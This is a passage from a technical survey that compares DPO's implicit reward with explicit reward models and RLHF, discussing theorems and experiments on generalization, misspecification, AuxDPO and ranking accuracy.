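The tie between "Certainly" and "Nope" holds however long training lasts, provided that every training response is a single token and the representations stay fixed. Let $U^0$ be the output matrix before training. Both responses in a pair follow the same prompt, so the sum inside the logarithm is the same for both and cancels from the margin:

$$\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) = \beta\,\langle U_{y_w} - U_{y_l},\, h_x\rangle - \beta\,\langle U^0_{y_w} - U^0_{y_l},\, h_x\rangle$$

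The loss depends only on this margin, which contains only two rows of the output matrix. Its gradient for every other row is zero. If the tokens $a$ and $b$ never appear as responses in training, their rows stay where they started, so $U_a = U_a^0$ and $U_b = U_b^0$. For any prompt, therefore,

$$\hat r(x,a) - \hat r(x,b) = \beta\,\langle (U_a - U^0_a) - (U_b - U^0_b),\, h_x\rangle = 0$$

Counting a tie as half correct, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50% on such pairs throughout training, because the model never processes a one-token response when scoring it. The representation $h_x$ covers only the prompt, so the meaning of the response can affect the score only through its row of the output matrix, which training hasn't changed. An explicit reward model processes the response before scoring it.

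The full theorem compares the two kinds of reward under these conditions. It also assumes that the learning rate is sufficiently small and that both models can rank every training pair correctly. Both then learn the training set perfectly. On unseen tokens, the implicit reward stays at 50% accuracy, whereas the explicit model eventually ranks correctly at least the pairs that one direction in representation space ranks correctly. This is the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected training responses by the widest margin. The guarantee depends on the representations, and if they don't separate good responses from bad ones, the explicit model may do no better than chance.

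The implicit reward has a better chance in real training, which updates the whole network. $h_x$ then changes too, and a change that raises the score of "Yes" may also raise the score of "Certainly" if their rows are similar. Longer responses also have many words in common. Razin and colleagues note that without the assumption of fixed representations, the equation keeps the same terms but gains others that depend on the network's architecture and are hard to interpret. The theorem therefore identifies a mechanism but does not predict a real model's accuracy or imply failure on new prompts. Im and Li had already proved, under similar conditions, that an implicit reward can generalize well to new prompts if the responses appeared in training.

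### Agreement and disagreement in new words

For a controlled test, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask a language model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that express agreement, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both kinds of reward on 80 prompts and kept another 40 for testing. The paraphrased test pairs set responses such as "My response would be certainly" against responses such as "I lean toward nope". The accuracies are averages over four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and three random seeds:

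| Responses | Prompts | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training | 100% | 100% |
| Original | New | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | Training | 100% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrased | New | 100% | 1.9% |

The implicit reward worked on new prompts, as Im and Li's result would suggest, but failed on new wording. The pattern was the same at other learning rates and values of beta. The explicit models' success also fits the theorem. Even before training, the widest-margin direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly in the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them in the base models.

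An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit reward ranked almost all the paraphrased pairs in the wrong order. The one-token theorem predicts only a tie. Negative coefficients can produce a reversal, but the responses' wording suggests a more specific cause. Two of the four rejected training responses begin with "My", and so do both paraphrases that express agreement. Training makes "My" less likely as the first word, which probably lowers the reward of those paraphrases whatever comes next. The paraphrases that express disagreement begin with "I", which opens none of the training responses.

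This would still be a superficial cue of the kind Razin and colleagues describe, and it did not mislead the explicit models. But accuracy might have been much closer to 50% for paraphrases with different openings. The experiment is good evidence that wording can override meaning in an implicit reward, but it doesn't reliably show how much a typical paraphrase lowers accuracy.

### Tests on chat and mathematics

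The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters and three seeds each. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward either on 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems. To create the token-level shift in chat, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning.

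| Training data | Test data | Shift | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | None | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, paraphrased | Token-level | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, French | Token-level | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, Spanish | Token-level | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench mathematics | Domain | 51.3 | 73.7 |
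| UltraFeedback | RewardMATH | Domain | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| UltraFeedback | RewardBench code | Domain | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH | None | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench mathematics | Token-level | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | UltraFeedback, average of all four versions | Domain | 48.1 | 46.1 |
| RewardMATH | RewardBench code | Domain | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model was more accurate than the implicit reward on the paraphrased responses in all 18 comparisons (six models with three seeds each). Its average accuracy over the paraphrases and translations was 66.5%, compared with 60.2% for the implicit reward.

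The implicit reward was already 10.6 points behind on the original responses, so these averages do not show that rewording hurts it more. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of reward by between 6 and 7 points. Translation lowered the explicit model's accuracy by about 10 points and the implicit reward's by only about 3, perhaps because the implicit reward had less accuracy to lose. Razin and colleagues argue that the original test set is itself close to a token-level shift, since its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but not in wording. That is plausible, but it makes the chat results weaker evidence for their explanation, because many other weaknesses in the implicit reward could also lower its accuracy on every test set.

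The gap on familiar chat data also conflicts with Lin and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of reward are about equally accurate there. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap, since changing the learning rate and beta left the pattern unchanged on the largest model. The small training set may matter more. With only 2,000 pairs, many words in the test responses will have appeared rarely or never in training, which is the situation the theorem describes.

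After training on RewardMATH, the explicit and implicit rewards both ranked about 97% of new RewardMATH pairs correctly. On the mathematics items from RewardBench, the explicit model reached 98.8%, but the implicit reward reached only 51.5%. After training on chat, the implicit reward scored 73.7% on the same items, so training on mathematics made it worse at judging mathematics in this format. It had evidently learned something specific to the way RewardMATH's solutions are written. This comparison isolates the effect of wording less well than paraphrasing does, because the items come from a separate benchmark and weren't matched in meaning to the training data.

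The implicit reward did better under domain shift. It averaged 72.0% accuracy on the three mathematics and code tests after UltraFeedback training, against 62.1% for the explicit model. On code, it was more accurate in 72% of the comparisons and tied to within a point in the rest. After training on mathematics, it led by nearly 14 points on code. Both kinds of reward fell slightly below chance on chat after that training, so their similar scores there don't indicate robustness. The advantage comes from code and one of the two mathematics tests. Razin and colleagues leave its cause to future work.

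On the UltraFeedback test set, the explicit model also separated the two responses in a pair more widely than the implicit reward did. The gap between the two scores, relative to the overall spread of each reward's scores, was 1.01 for the explicit model and 0.81 for the implicit reward. Razin and others had previously shown that reinforcement learning makes slow progress when a reward barely distinguishes between responses, so the explicit model has an advantage in training that accuracy doesn't measure.

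### Does an implicit reward model have to learn to generate?

A rival explanation is that an implicit reward might be harder to learn because it comes from a policy that also has to write answers, while an explicit reward model only has to check them. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, a difference known as the generation-verification gap.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of this argument in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, although they mainly want to explain why RLHF tends to produce better policies than DPO. They prove that the two methods would reach the same policy if explicit reward models and policies could represent the same set of rewards and optimization were exact. The reward model cannot add information about preferences, because it is trained on the same data that DPO uses.

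In practice, training an explicit reward model gave better results than DPO alone. The task was summarizing Reddit posts, and both methods used the same human labels, starting model and loss. A revised version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports win rates for Pythia 1.4B against human-written summaries, judged by GPT-4o. DPO reached 49.7%, and a second pass over the same pairs raised this to 52.2%. Using new summaries from the policy in the second round instead, ranked by the explicit reward model, raised it to 59.3%.

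Swamy and colleagues suggest that people's preferences often follow a fairly simple reward, which a network can learn from limited data. Reinforcement learning then has to consider only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. Writing the reward as a sum of log-probabilities doesn't avoid the harder search. For a policy that is optimal for a reward $r$ (with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model), the score of choosing token $a$ after the text $s$ is

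$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ beginning with } (s,a)} e^{r(y)}$$

The sum runs over every way of finishing the response, so to get the probability of one token right, the network has to account for everything that could follow it. This amounts to solving the generation problem.

Several results from Swamy and colleagues fit this account. Explicit reward models had higher validation accuracy than models trained on summed log-probabilities, even without a reference model. Explicit reward models much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as larger ones did, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. The second round also gave little or no advantage when the researchers removed the gap in difficulty between checking and writing. For two-word summaries, which require almost no planning, the gain was about one point at most. There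 was no gain when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in order, with a human-written one. A model that has learned the human summary well enough to compute this score can also write that summary.

Razin and colleagues dispute only the claim about reward accuracy. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one even when its policy almost never produces a correct answer. The proof uses the KL-regularized optimal policy for a reward of $\delta > 0$ for correct responses and 0 for all others. This policy's implicit reward is exactly $\delta$ higher for every correct response than for any incorrect one, but its chance of answering correctly is at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$ times the reference model's. With $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, that factor is about 148. If the reference model is right once in a billion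 attempts, the new policy is right at most about once in seven million.

Razin and colleagues also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network. They trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route as the chosen response and one invalid route as the rejected response. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward was 99.3% accurate and the explicit reward model was 98.0% accurate. The policy behind the implicit reward wrote no valid routes in one attempt at each training and test network.

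This refutes the idea that an implicit reward model must become a good generator before it can judge well. It does not fully answer Swamy and colleagues, because the theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists. To generate from that policy one token at a time, a network would need to compute at each point how likely the reference model is to finish correctly, which is about as hard as computing $Q$. The experiment is more persuasive on this point because ordinary training did find an accurate judge. However, the task may have allowed a shortcut. A policy can penalize most invalid routes by lowering the probability of steps between unconnected points, without working out which routes are still possible. Judging a summary may not allow such a local check.

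The two explanations could both be right about different things. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may help explain why policies trained with RLHF beat those trained with DPO, and in a talk on the paper they offer the dependence on tokens as another reason. Measuring reward accuracy on two-word summaries would be a good way to separate the explanations. If the implicit reward is less accurate because generation is difficult, the deficit should disappear on such short responses. If it is less accurate because it depends on tokens, the deficit should remain whenever the test summaries use words that were rare in training.

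### Other explanations and possible remedies

Two further differences between the rewards could have caused the gap. An explicit model normally uses only the representation of the finished response, while the implicit reward also depends on representations of unfinished text, which may be misleading. The implicit reward also subtracts the reference model's log-probability. Razin and colleagues tested both differences by training an explicit model on the average representation across all positions and an implicit one without a reference model. With Llama 3.1 8B and UltraFeedback, both variants behaved much like the originals. Unfinished text could still matter in tasks where the last token reverses the meaning of a response. The reference model may matter too, since Swamy and colleagues found that including it in training lowered validation accuracy on summaries.

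A third kind of reward model reads a prompt and response followed by a question such as "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and uses the probability of "Yes" as its reward. After UltraFeedback training, Razin and colleagues found it 66.6% accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, about the same as the explicit model. After RewardMATH training, it scored 91.8% on the RewardBench mathematics items, compared with 51.5% for the implicit reward. Token probabilities can therefore make a robust reward if the model reads the whole response first and always scores the same token. The implicit reward is fragile because it scores the tokens of the response itself.

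Gao and colleagues cite this analysis as a reason to be cautious about using implicit rewards in reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. They are most concerned about methods that score many candidate tokens at each step, including tokens the policy did not choose, because a reward that favours superficial features could then reinforce many wrong continuations at once. Their prefix-trained reward was better at finding errors in ProcessBench's unfamiliar format, but that test doesn't separate better handling of new wording from better scoring of individual steps. Even with this reward, updating the unchosen candidates as well raised the average accuracy of Qwen3 0.6B only from 16.3% to 16.7%.

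*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) instead attributes poor generalization to the noise that arises when training divides credit for a single final outcome among many tokens. It rewards whole turns of a conversation rather than individual tokens. Larger units may well reduce noise, but if a turn's reward is still a sum of log-ratios over its tokens, a paraphrase of the turn can change it.

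The theory also suggests a simpler remedy, which is to include several wordings of each response in the training data, so that fewer words are new at test time. Razin and colleagues did not try this. Testing it would take little effort with the paraphrasing method they used for evaluation, although the paraphrases would have to differ in their openings as well as their key words.

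## When the fitted reward differs from the reward behind the preferences

Even unlimited training data covering every wording would not guarantee a correct implicit reward. A network with a fixed number of parameters can produce only some policies, and so only some implicit rewards. If the reward behind the preferences isn't one of them, DPO will fit a different one. Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the truth, and Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO is a misspecified estimator of the reward.

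### The closest reward the network can express

In the talk *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, Gopalan (2025) describes the ideal policy in DPO's derivation as a model in which one can adjust each output's probability independently. In a real model, changing a weight to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards that the network can produce, and suppose the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with a true reward $r^*$. With unlimited labels and perfect optimization, DPO finds

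$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x,y,y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{r^*}(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

where $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares the two responses. Each KL term measures how far the preference probability implied by $r$ is from the true one. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, every term can be zero and the counts make no difference. Otherwise DPO accepts errors on some pairs to reduce errors on others, and the most frequent pairs have the most influence.

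An explicit reward model also has a limited number of parameters, and it minimizes the same sum over the rewards it can produce. The two methods differ because RLHF then looks for the best policy for the learned reward, whereas DPO uses the policy's limited flexibility to match preference probabilities, which may lead to a different policy.

### An example with one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues construct a case with no prompt, three responses and a policy with a single parameter $\theta$. The policy gives the responses $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ probabilities proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. The reference model has $\theta = 0$, so it gives each response a probability of one third. The true rewards are 1, 2 and 0.

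Apart from a shared constant, the implicit rewards are $u$, $-u$ and 0, with $u = \beta\theta$. The three kinds of comparison call for different values of $u$. The true gap between $a_1$ and $a_3$ is one point, which requires $u = 1$. The one-point gap between $a_2$ and $a_1$ requires $u = -0.5$, and the two-point gap between $a_2$ and $a_3$ requires $u = -2$. The result therefore depends on which pairs the dataset contains most often:

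| Training | Comparisons ($a_1a_2$, $a_2a_3$, $a_1a_3$) | $\theta$ | Probabilities of $a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$ | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.00 |
| DPO | 5, 5, 50 | 0.40 | 0.47, 0.21, 0.32 | 0.90 |
| DPO | 10, 10, 10 | −0.43 | 0.21, 0.48, 0.31 | 1.17 |

When most comparisons are between $a_1$ and $a_3$, DPO makes the best response the least likely one, and the expected reward falls below the reference model's. The calculation uses the exact preference probabilities, so noise doesn't explain the result. RLHF with the correct reward could not lower the expected reward in this way. The reference model has a KL penalty of zero, so any policy that scores at least as well as it does on the RLHF objective has at least as high an expected reward.

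Both the reward and the policy are wrong here, but a standard accuracy test might not reveal this. The implicit reward correctly ranks $a_1$ above $a_3$, and this pair makes up 50 of the 60 comparisons. On a test set with the same mix, the reward would rank the truly better response higher 83% of the time. The reward from the balanced dataset would do so only 17% of the time, although it leads to a much better policy.

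It is unclear how much this matters for large models. Gopalan points out in the talk that a model with 7 or 13 billion parameters cannot express every possible score for every possible string. This means the model cannot express some rewards, but it doesn't show how far people's actual preferences are from the nearest reward the model can express. Large networks can often fit all their training pairs, as Razin and colleagues' models did in the test with agreement and disagreement. The limits are tighter when developers train only a small part of the network. One could test for misspecification by training on the same pairs several times and weighting the pairs differently each time. With enough data, the weighting should affect the result only if the network can't fit all the preference probabilities.

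### A correction for the policy

AuxDPO, the method Gopalan and colleagues propose, relies on an approximation that holds when beta is large and the policy stays close to the reference model. In that case, the RLHF solution depends on the reward only through the average of $r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the reference model's responses. Adding an offset $\delta(x,y)$ to the reward therefore doesn't change the best policy if the average of $\delta(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is zero.

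AuxDPO gives every training response an offset of this kind and learns the offsets together with the policy. The margin in the loss becomes

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \delta(x,y_w) - \delta(x,y_l)$$

and a penalty keeps the weighted average of the offsets near zero. In the example, the condition requires $a_1$ and $a_2$ to have the same offset. Offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 with $u = -0.5$ reproduce the true rewards 1, 2 and 0 exactly, so the counts no longer matter. With either dataset, AuxDPO arrives at $\theta = -0.50$ and an expected reward of 1.20.

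This improves the policy, but the implicit reward is still wrong. Without the offsets it is −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which ranks $a_3$ above $a_1$. The policy isn't quite optimal either. The published numbers correspond to a beta of 1, where the RLHF objective peaks at a $\theta$ of about −1, with an expected reward of 1.42. AuxDPO's solution instead matches the large-beta approximation. Common values of beta, around 0.1 or lower, are probably even further from the range where that approximation works.

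Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on three language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model either on UltraFeedback or on part of the benchmark used for testing. AuxDPO improved ranking accuracy more than DPO in all 12 comparisons. They also had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Their comparison included two variants of DPO: IPO, which aims for a fixed margin, and DPOP, which penalizes a fall in the chosen response's probability.

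| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

These are large gains in the policy. Neither test measures the accuracy of the implicit reward or includes RLHF, so the results don't show that AuxDPO gets closer to the RLHF solution.

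The theory may not explain the gains either. Many sets of offsets satisfy the condition across all possible responses, but a training batch has only a few responses, and their gradients in a model with 8 billion parameters are almost certainly linearly independent. This means only offsets of zero satisfy the condition exactly within the batch. Gopalan and colleagues use a soft penalty and a small bonus that keeps the offsets away from zero, so some of the benefit could come from another effect, such as offsets absorbing the influence of wrong labels. However, AuxDPO did significantly better than DPO when they trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter inside it, which fits their explanation because misspecification should be worst in those cases.

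### Limits of the reward model and of the policy

RLHF can also go wrong if its reward model is too limited. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out whether RLHF or DPO produces the better policy in each case, assuming unlimited data and perfect optimization. It measures policy quality by the RLHF objective with the true reward.

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
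|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF is at least as good | Either can win |

Their example of an RLHF advantage uses essentially the same one-parameter policy as before, but with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and equally frequent comparisons. The comparisons pull $u$ equally in both directions, so DPO leaves it at zero. The policy stays uniform, and the implicit reward is the same for every response. RLHF can still improve the policy by moving nearly all the probability to $a_1$ or $a_2$, since either choice avoids $a_3$. With a beta of 0.1, the RLHF policy scores about 0.89 and the DPO policy 0.67.

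The results reverse if the reward model has this limitation and the policy does not. The reward model learns to give all three responses the same reward, so RLHF leaves the policy at the reference model, which scores 0.67. DPO finds the best policy, which scores 0.96.

If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and DPO learn the same reward and end with the same policy, even if that reward is wrong. Misspecification alone is therefore not a reason to prefer RLHF. RLHF has an advantage in Gopalan and colleagues' analysis because they assume that its first stage has learned the true reward.

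With large models, either RLHF or DPO could have the advantage. Shi and colleagues, like Swamy and colleagues, argue that a policy has a harder function to learn than a reward model of the same size, which favours RLHF. But developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues mention InstructGPT, which combined a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy, and a gap that wide could favour DPO.

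They also tested the predictions on GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using another model's scores as the true reward. They limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. They used online DPO, which collects comparisons of new responses during training. RLHF did better when the policy was limited and the reward was perfect, while DPO did better when the reward model was limited and the policy was not. The results support the theory, but the perfect reward was the true reward, which real projects don't have, rather than one learned from comparisons.

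Shi and colleagues also studied reward accuracy when data are limited. In a two-token task where the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, they prove that an explicit reward model trained on $n$ comparisons can reach a squared error in its margins of about $k \log d / n$, while the implicit reward's error is at least of order $d/n$. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the second bound is about 14 times the first, ignoring constants. The implicit reward can't benefit from the true reward's simplicity in this way because its score for the first token also includes the value of what may follow, which can depend on all the features.

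In the proof of this gap, the reward model reaches the lower error only if training searches directly for a small set of relevant features, which is usually too slow when there are many features. A faster method has a weaker guarantee, of order $\sqrt{k \log d / n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ at the sample sizes for which Shi and colleagues prove the lower bound on DPO's error. Ordinary reward model training uses neither method. Still, when Shi and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models from GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the explicit one was more accurate as data became scarce.

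### Objections to the policy that DPO aims for

*Explicit Preference Optimization* criticizes DPO even when the network can represent any policy. Its ideal is a policy whose probabilities match people's votes, so that a response preferred by 75% of annotators over another has three times the other's probability:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x) + \pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}$$

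*Explicit Preference Optimization* considers the case when the reference model matches this ideal on some prompts but not on others. It proves, under mild conditions, that DPO, IPO and a wide family of similar losses cannot improve the model on the prompts where it falls short without making it worse on the rest.

If the ideal policy and the reference model both give three responses to a good prompt probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, DPO with a beta of 1 changes these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The implicit reward is still accurate, because it differs between responses by exactly as much as the true reward does. RLHF with the true reward would also produce this policy. The theorem is therefore an objection to the goal that DPO shares with RLHF, not to the log-ratio as a measure of reward.

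A second objection is that as beta approaches zero, DPO puts all the probability on the most popular response instead of approaching the ideal policy. RLHF does this too. This behavior is a drawback for someone who wants varied answers, but not for someone who wants the best answer every time.

The ideal is also unrealistic for whole responses. An ideal reference model would give a 20-token answer and a 200-token answer the same probability if annotators liked them equally, but language models usually give the longer one a far lower probability. The reference model will therefore be ideal on few real prompts.

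Two further objections apply more directly to real training. First, when each pair has only one label, the policies that minimize the DPO loss do not depend on the reference model or on beta, which affects both the policy and the size of the implicit rewards. Second, trained models still resemble their reference model in practice because of constraints such as early stopping and weight decay, but the link between DPO and RLHF assumes optimization without such constraints. Using them therefore weakens the argument that the result is the RLHF solution. *Explicit Preference Optimization* doesn't estimate how large the resulting error is.

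Its alternative method, EXPO, does not use an implicit reward. One version computes a preference probability from the policy's probabilities for the two responses, as in the formula above, and trains it towards a weighted average of the reference model's preference probability and the annotators'. The reported results evaluate only the policy. With Llama 3 8B, this version reached a length-controlled win rate of 20.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 16.7% for DPO. Without the length correction, the two were practically tied at 14.6%.

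### When the log-ratio is the only right form

Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, defend the log-ratio by starting from how a dataset comes about. Suppose the chosen responses come from the reference model and the rejected ones from a worse policy $\pi_l$. For two responses, one from each source, the probability that $y_1$ is the chosen one is

$$\sigma\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_l(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)}{\pi_l(y_2)}\right)$$

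This is the Bradley-Terry model with $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_l)$ as the true reward. Won and colleagues then assume that the change from the worse policy to the reference model has the same form as the change from the reference model to the target policy $\pi^*$:

$$\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi_l(y)} \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

Under this condition, the true reward is $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant. Fitting a reward to the preferences provably recovers the target policy only if the reward has the form $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a constant. The implicit reward and the policy are then both exactly right.

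The condition also determines which distribution the rejected responses should come from. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, training on data of this kind would recover the optimal policy only if 83% of the rejected responses were A, 15% were B and 2% were C. Real datasets don't follow such a formula, and many contain answers from several models.

The theorem assumes that the policy can match any target and that the data cover all responses, so it does not contradict Gopalan and colleagues. It shows that the log-ratio is the right form for certain data. They show that a limited network may be unable to produce the right log-ratio.

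Won and colleagues confirmed the theorem on artificial data that met the condition, where DPO came closer to the target policy than four other methods. For a more realistic test, they trained Mistral 7B on the preference datasets UltraFeedback and Magpie-Pro. They used either the log-ratio or $\beta \log \pi$, which omits the reference model and would be the right form if preferences directly reflected the target policy's probabilities. Policies trained with the log-ratio gave answers that scored higher on a separate reward model.

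They conclude that these datasets describe how the reference model should change rather than the policy it should become. That would count against the ideal in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, but the experiment doesn't test EXPO, which keeps the policy close to the reference model in another way. Leaving out the reference model also removes a restraint on training, which could lower the scores regardless of what the preferences describe.

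## Testing whether the model's behaviour follows its implicit reward

A response can have the higher implicit reward and still be the one the model is less likely to write. In the pair scored earlier, the reward favours the chosen response by 0.4, yet the policy gives the rejected response about 400 times the probability. Both can be true because the policy's preference between two responses combines the reference model's preference with the reward margin:

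$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} + \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

For that pair the equation reads −6 = −10 + 4, so the reference model's preference outweighs the reward.

This equation is an identity, so no experiment could find a policy that violates it. Experiments can measure how often the reward outweighs the reference model, and test whether people want the responses that become more likely during training.

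### Ranking accuracy and reward accuracy

Reward accuracy requires only the last term of the equation above to be positive, while ranking accuracy requires the whole right-hand side to be. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that most preference-tuned models have a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. The table gives its results on AlpacaFarm, where the share of raters who preferred each response is known. The first two models were trained with DPO and the last two with RLHF.

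| Model | Ranking accuracy | Ranking accuracy per token | Ideal accuracy (median) | Ideal accuracy per token (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 53% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 54% | 93% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% | 97% |

The scores below 50% are largely due to length, since annotators tend to prefer longer answers. Dividing each log-probability by the number of tokens brings all four models slightly above chance, but nobody knows how to sample from these per-token scores, so they describe the model's output less directly. The 60% figure also covers tests of unequal difficulty. For UltraFeedback, a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, and a random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

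Ranking accuracy is only an indirect measure of behaviour. A response with a log-probability of −36 has about one chance in four quadrillion of being generated, so the policy in the worked example would practically never write either response. Its output depends on the probabilities it gives to responses outside the pair. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study what training does, and do not recommend it as a measure of model quality.

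### What perfect training would achieve

The last two columns of the table come from a theorem about the KL-regularized optimum. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of raters prefers $y_w$ and the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. The true reward gap is then $\log \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, and putting this into the equation above gives

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

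If 70% of raters prefer the chosen answer in a pair, the reward gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or 0.847. With a beta of 0.1 and a reference log-ratio of −10, as in the worked example, dividing the gap by beta gives 8.47, and adding the reference log-ratio gives the optimal policy's log-ratio, −1.53. Even a perfectly trained policy would then produce the rejected answer about 4.6 times as often as the chosen one. With a beta of 0.05, the same gap would add 16.9 to the reference log-ratio, and the policy would produce the chosen answer about 1,000 times as often as the rejected one.

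The optimum ranks a pair correctly only if $\alpha$ exceeds $\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the log of how many times more probable the rejected answer is than the chosen one under the reference model. Here $c$ is 10 and the threshold is 73%.

Chen and colleagues used this formula to calculate how accurately an ideal policy would rank each pair, over a range of values for beta. The four models' accuracies are 19 to 59 percentage points below the median ideal accuracy, a difference the researchers call the alignment gap.

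The size of the gap depends on how one treats unanimous votes. When every rater chooses the same answer, the formula gives an infinite ratio, so Chen and colleagues replaced 100% with a slightly lower share. A share of 99% would add 46 to the log-ratio at a beta of 0.1, enough to overturn most reference models' rankings. But if only a few people rated the pair, the true share could easily be 80%, which would add only 14. The ideal accuracies are therefore probably too high, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 59 points.

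### Why DPO rarely reverses a ranking

Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, using three seeds for each model, and tracked how the rankings of 1,000 training pairs changed. The loss fell steadily and the reward margins grew, but when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

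A second theorem gives the loss at which a pair's ranking becomes correct. The policy ranks the pair correctly if and only if

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l) \le -\log \sigma(\beta c)$$

The reward margin equals $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio plus $\beta c$, so the policy's log-ratio reaches zero exactly when the margin reaches $\beta c$.

Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. In the worked example, the loss has fallen to 0.51 but would have to reach 0.31 before the ranking changed. Many real pairs are much harder to re-rank. In the data that Yang and colleagues examined, the reference model's log-ratios had a standard deviation of about 47. At a beta of 0.1, the loss on a pair with $c = 47$ must fall to about 0.009 before the ranking changes. By the time the ranking changes, the gradient's weight on a pair has also fallen, to 0.27 for $c = 10$ and to 0.009 for $c = 47$.

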